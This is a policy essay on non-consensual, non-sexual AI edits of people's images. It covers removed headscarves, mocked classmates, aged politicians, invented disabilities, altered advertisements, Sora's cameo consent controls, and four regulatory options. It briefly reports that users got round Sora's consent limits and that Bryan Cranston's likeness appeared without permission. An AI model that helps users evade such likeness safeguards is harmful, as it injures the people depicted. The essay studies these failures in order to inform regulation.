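Changing someone's appearance in an image has many innocent uses, unlike undressing a stranger. A surgeon may show a patient how her face should look after an operation, film-makers age actors, and cartoonists have long exaggerated people's noses. People also edit pictures of themselves. A trans man may alter his old school photographs, and nobody else has any business objecting.

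Whether such an edit is cruel depends on its caption and audience, as with the mayor's darkened skin. A rule based only on what the picture shows therefore treats jokes, art and abuse the same way.

One reply is that harm is the wrong test. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) compares a deepfake to trespass, which wrongs the owner even if the trespasser breaks nothing. Kirkpatrick argues that someone who makes a pornographic deepfake likewise wrongs the woman in it, even if nobody else can ever see it, because the maker has taken away her decision about what others may do with her face and voice. He allows artistic depiction and private imagination but objects to software that uses a person's biometric features as raw material.

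He accepts that some readers will not share his intuition about the private case and does not claim to convince them. His argument also fits some edits better than others. It rests partly on our interest in being the only source of the actions people attribute to us. An invented speech violates that interest, and so does a picture that falsely shows a woman going out without her headscarf, but a picture that makes a man heavier attributes no action to him.

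Kirkpatrick's account also doesn't settle how serious the wrong is. He discusses the philosopher Carl Öhman, who locates the wrong of pornographic deepfakes in a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick objects that a rich white man would be wronged by one too, and concludes that oppression explains why some cases are worse. That seems right for race as well. Darkening Levy Armstrong's skin is worse than tanning a banker's face because of the history it draws on. The comparison with trespass supports a right to have the picture taken down more than it supports a new crime punishable by prison, since in England an ordinary trespasser usually faces a civil claim.

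Five cases show how well the existing rules handle these changes. Each raises the questions of whether any law defines the edit, whose consent counts, what state of mind the maker must have, and who has to act.

### A headscarf removed from a private woman's photograph

Amina always wears a headscarf in public. A stranger copies a street photograph from her profile and posts a realistic version in which her hair is uncovered. No intimate-image law clearly covers this, and even Australia's provision on religious attire probably doesn't apply because she was in the street. If she lives in the EU, she has a reasonable case under data protection law.

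Only Amina's consent matters, but a moderator cannot know what the scarf means to her. She could say in a removal request that she always wears one, and attach the original photograph to show what was changed. The maker's state of mind is easy to establish, because anyone who typed "take off her hijab" saw the scarf and wanted it gone, and would struggle to explain why he thought she had agreed.

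Platforms have little legal reason to act because most of these edits are legal. X's promise in January to remove illegal content made with Grok therefore did not cover most of them, and many of the posts about religious clothing stayed online, according to a report archived by the AI Incident Database.

A rule against images that leave out a person's religious dress would also cover too little. WIRED found that Grok users added such dress to women as well as removing it. A rule against any change to religious dress would cover too much, including a costume designer's sketches and a carnival joke between friends.

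### A classmate's skin or weight changed for mockery

If a 15-year-old alters a photo to make a classmate look much heavier or darker-skinned and sends it to a group chat with a joke, no intimate-image law applies. Denmark's proposed likeness right covers only pictures made available to the public, so a small private chat may fall outside it.

The classmate did not consent, but teenagers rarely ask before they put a friend's face through a filter, so a law has to use intent to humiliate, not lack of consent, to separate bullying from play. Motive tests serve victims of fake nudes badly because the picture is a violation whatever the sender wanted. In this case, though, the motive is most of the wrong, and the message sent with the picture often reveals it. The drawback is that "it was only a joke" becomes the obvious defence, and among friends it will sometimes be true.

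The school is best placed to act, and it can do so the same day. A criminal offence would mostly catch children, as South Korea's crackdown on sexual deepfakes did. Toolmakers could help but have not done so reliably. The campaign group Ekō set up teenage accounts on OpenAI's Sora and made racist caricatures within a few clicks, although it did not test pictures of real classmates.

A realism test would also leave a gap in this case. A crude cartoon of a fat classmate can hurt as much as a convincing picture, because everyone in the chat already knows what he looks like and the insult does not depend on fooling them.

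### A politician made to look old or ill

An opponent could post a video in which a 60-year-old senator looks 85 and her hands shake. If the video is plainly a cartoon, no law should stop it, and a consent requirement would give politicians a veto over their critics. If it is realistic and unlabelled, viewers may take it as evidence about her health, which many will care about when they vote. The video then resembles a false statement of fact, but a defamation court might find that it does not lower her reputation, because illness is no disgrace.

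American law would also require a knowing or reckless falsehood. The senator can answer by appearing in public, a remedy that Amina and the classmate do not have. Fast removal by platforms is therefore harder to justify here, especially in the last days of a campaign, when a wrongly deleted joke would be restored too late to matter.

Consent rules also fail to cover deceptive alterations that the person shown has agreed to. If the senator is 85 and her own campaign makes her look 60, voters are equally misled, but no likeness law applies because she consented. Only a disclosure rule like the one in the EU's AI Act addresses this.

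The Levy Armstrong picture shows how a satire exception can fail. An official published a realistic picture with no sign that it was altered, then defended it as a meme. If courts relied on the publisher's description of the image, the exception would cover almost anything. They would need to ask what a viewer would have understood on seeing it.

### A realistic video that invents a disability

If someone posts a convincing video that gives a teacher without a disability slurred speech and a severe tremor, European data protection law may treat it as false information about her health. The Danish right would cover the video as long as people recognise her. Defamation law would help her only by treating a disability as shameful.

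Legislators could repeat that insult in a new offence if they listed disability among "degrading" changes, because they would be telling disabled people that it is humiliating to resemble them. They could avoid this by punishing the intent to humiliate a particular person, whichever trait the maker altered. Exceptions would still have to cover drama and medical training films.

The Instagram accounts with Down syndrome faces use software to replace the creator's face, so a likeness claim fails once viewers can no longer recognise her. When an app swapped out a woman's face in a similar way, a Beijing court protected her under data law instead. Copyright may be quicker, as the test on X suggested, since a creator who filmed herself usually owns the video. An offence that required intent to distress would not cover these accounts, because their owners want money.

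None of these laws helps people with Down syndrome themselves. The videos mock and sexualise them as a group, but show no real person with Down syndrome who could complain. The same is true of the Sora clips in Futurism's *Sora Is Being Used to Brutally Mock Fat People*, which appear to show invented people. Rules based on individual consent cannot address this harm to a group.

### An advertisement with an altered face

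Existing law works best on advertising, because American publicity laws already cover the use of a stranger's portrait without permission. The case is harder when a model signs a contract and the company then lightens her skin, because she agreed to the advertisement but not to the change. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, call this a "consent gap", meaning that a person can agree to the first use of her data but cannot meaningfully agree to all the outputs it might later produce. A contract could borrow the English rule on requests and name the changes that need fresh permission. Without such a list, a strict rule would require signed permission for every blemish a retoucher removes.

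Labelling laws add less protection than they seem to. New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers" since June 2026, but Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, points out that the term excludes anyone recognisable as a real person. The rule therefore does not cover altered images of a recognisable model.

Advertisers may also rely on AI to check permissions, so Ren tested how well ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi did it. Ren supplied pictures of Ren's own face with a record of what the subject had permitted, and asked whether a marketing team could use them. When the prompt stated that use required valid permission, no system approved any of 540 requests that lacked it, including requests made after the subject had withdrawn permission or agreed only to another purpose. The result was the same for a photograph in which the body shape and clothes had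 been edited.

The systems did worse when there was no permission on file but a note described the picture as AI-generated. They approved 5 of 30 such requests, and 8 of 30 when the note also named the marketing team as the file's copyright holder, compared with none of 29 when there was no note. In all 13 cases the picture was an AI-made portrait of Ren, and the system approved the request on the grounds that an AI-generated image showed no real person. The test used one face and 60 such requests, too few to show how common the mistake is, and the systems only made decisions, not pictures. But European law now requires AI labels on such images, so a checking system that misreads them would approve more unauthorised uses of people's faces as labelling spreads.

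### Sora's consent controls

A company can also build consent into the tool itself. In OpenAI's Sora, users controlled a recording of their own face and voice, called a "cameo" and later a "character". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that they could withdraw access at any time and see every video that used the recording, including other people's drafts. This addressed several problems that laws struggle with, because consent was recorded, users could withdraw it, and they did not have to search the internet for the resulting videos.

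On 5 October 2025 OpenAI let people add written limits on how others could use their cameos, because many wanted to share their likeness without giving up control over it. Creative Bloq reported that users soon found ways round the new controls. The actor Bryan Cranston then found his voice and likeness in Sora videos, though he had given no permission. OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) describes the joint statement that OpenAI then issued with his union and the main talent agencies.

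Dead people could not record a cameo or refuse one. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter complained (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). Cranston's union and King's family had the standing to get the company's attention within days, while an unknown teacher would have had to use the report button.

The most instructive failure broke no rules. The journalist Katie Notopoulos opened her cameo to everyone, and a stranger made a video in which she looked pregnant. She realised it was fetish content when she saw that his other videos all showed women with large pregnant bellies. She had agreed to let others use her face, but not to have her body shown in this way. The video would have looked innocent to a moderator who had not seen the others. In *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*,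 Willison (2025) doubts that any classifier could catch such content, given how many fetishes exist.

By March 2026 OpenAI offered a stricter setting that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. This was the closest any product described here came to a consent rule for altered bodies, though users had to turn it on. The company also let people make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone pictured had agreed. People who had enrolled could see and delete videos that others made of them, but anyone who had not enrolled depended on the uploader's word and the filters.

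The day after the date on its safety page, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora (AP, 2026), and the app went offline on 26 April. Downloads had fallen from a peak of more than 3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to IBTimes UK, which also mentions high costs. The closure makes it hard to say whether the consent controls would have become more reliable with time. OpenAI published no figures on how often they failed, and the known failures are those that journalists or celebrities noticed.

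In *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026), critics objected that the closure left people harmed by the videos without a remedy. A critique published by the Business & Human Rights Centre makes the broader point that controls inside one app do not help people find or challenge misuse elsewhere on the web. Both objections are fair. Once someone has downloaded a video and posted it on another site, the owner cannot remove that copy by deleting the video in Sora.

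### Four ways to regulate

Legislators who want to go further have four main options. They could extend intimate-image offences to non-sexual changes, create a narrow offence of realistic alteration meant to humiliate, give people a civil claim over their likeness, or put duties on the companies that make the tools. The table shows how each option would apply to the five cases, assuming it is drafted in its usual form and that the narrow offence and the civil claim include an exception for satire.

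| Case | Wider intimate-image offence | Narrow offence with intent to humiliate | Civil likeness claim | Duties on toolmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headscarf removed | Covers it, if the law names religious dress | Covers it only with proof of intent | Covers it, if the picture counts as an imitation | Tool can detect the change but not its meaning |
| Classmate mocked | Covers it, along with harmless filters | Covers it, and mostly catches children | Covers public posts, not small chats | Filters may stop the crudest requests |
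| Politician aged | Covers satire too | Exempts satire | Exempts satire, with disputes over realistic clips | Refusals would block satire |
| Invented disability | Covers a recognisable person | Misses people who do it for money | Fails if the face has gone | Tool can record or label the edit |
| Altered advert | Adds little to existing claims | Misses it | Covers it well | Helps only if the advertiser uses a tool that checks |

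Support for a wider intimate-image offence is clearest on religious dress, where the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee asked for one. Kirkpatrick's argument that making a deepfake can be a wrong before anyone sees it also gives the idea some support. The Law Commission preferred a shorter list, and its caution looks sound for race, age and weight, because an offence with no motive test would also cover the retirement card. Religious dress is a better candidate, since a woman can prove what she wears and what the original showed.

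A narrow offence that required proof of intent to humiliate would not cover the retirement card. Denmark's identity-theft offence is the nearest existing model. Kugler and Pace also leave some room for a narrow offence, suggesting that the law might punish a defamatory deepfake more heavily than a defamatory written story because people think the deepfake does more harm. Opponents can point to American rulings that protect cruel parody, and to how seldom English police charge anyone with intimate image abuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, notes that institutions adapted to earlier ways of faking photographs, which had already raised concern in a 1990 Newsweek article. The classmate's tormentor, however, does not need the skill that altering a picture convincingly required in 1990.

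Performers and their agents are the strongest supporters of a civil likeness right. During the dispute over Sora, United Talent Agency argued that creative industries rely on "controls, protections, and rightful compensation" (MPR News, 2025). *Forgiveness Before Permission* points out that some American states recognise no right of publicity, which is an argument for a federal one. But a law written to help actors get paid for their likenesses may serve Amina poorly, because she wants the image of her taken down. Scientific American describes how Sora's cameos might have become a kind of stock-photo library in which people set a price for their digital doubles. That would have given anyone short of money a reason to accept uses they disliked.

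Duties on toolmakers would take effect earliest, before the picture exists. Fontana and colleagues call for independent audits, better ways to report abuse, and safeguards that examine a whole conversation, because users often reach an abusive picture through a series of small edits. xAI and the US Justice Department have opposed much narrower duties in Minnesota, but the practical objection is stronger than this political one. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X's January fix dealt only with revealing clothing, although some users had also been asking for altered physical features. A filter could recognise the clothing but not the altered features.

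Even sexual abuse is difficult for software to detect. Fontana and colleagues' software initially flagged 2,643 conversations as sexual abuse, but after people checked the results, the estimate fell to about 1,500. A filter that had to recognise mockery of a stranger's weight would presumably make more mistakes. It would be much simpler for software to keep the original picture and the instruction for a limited time, if the law required it. If Amina complained, the company could then confirm that a user had asked to remove her scarf, and a person could decide what to do about it. However, the company would also have to store a record of every harmless edit.
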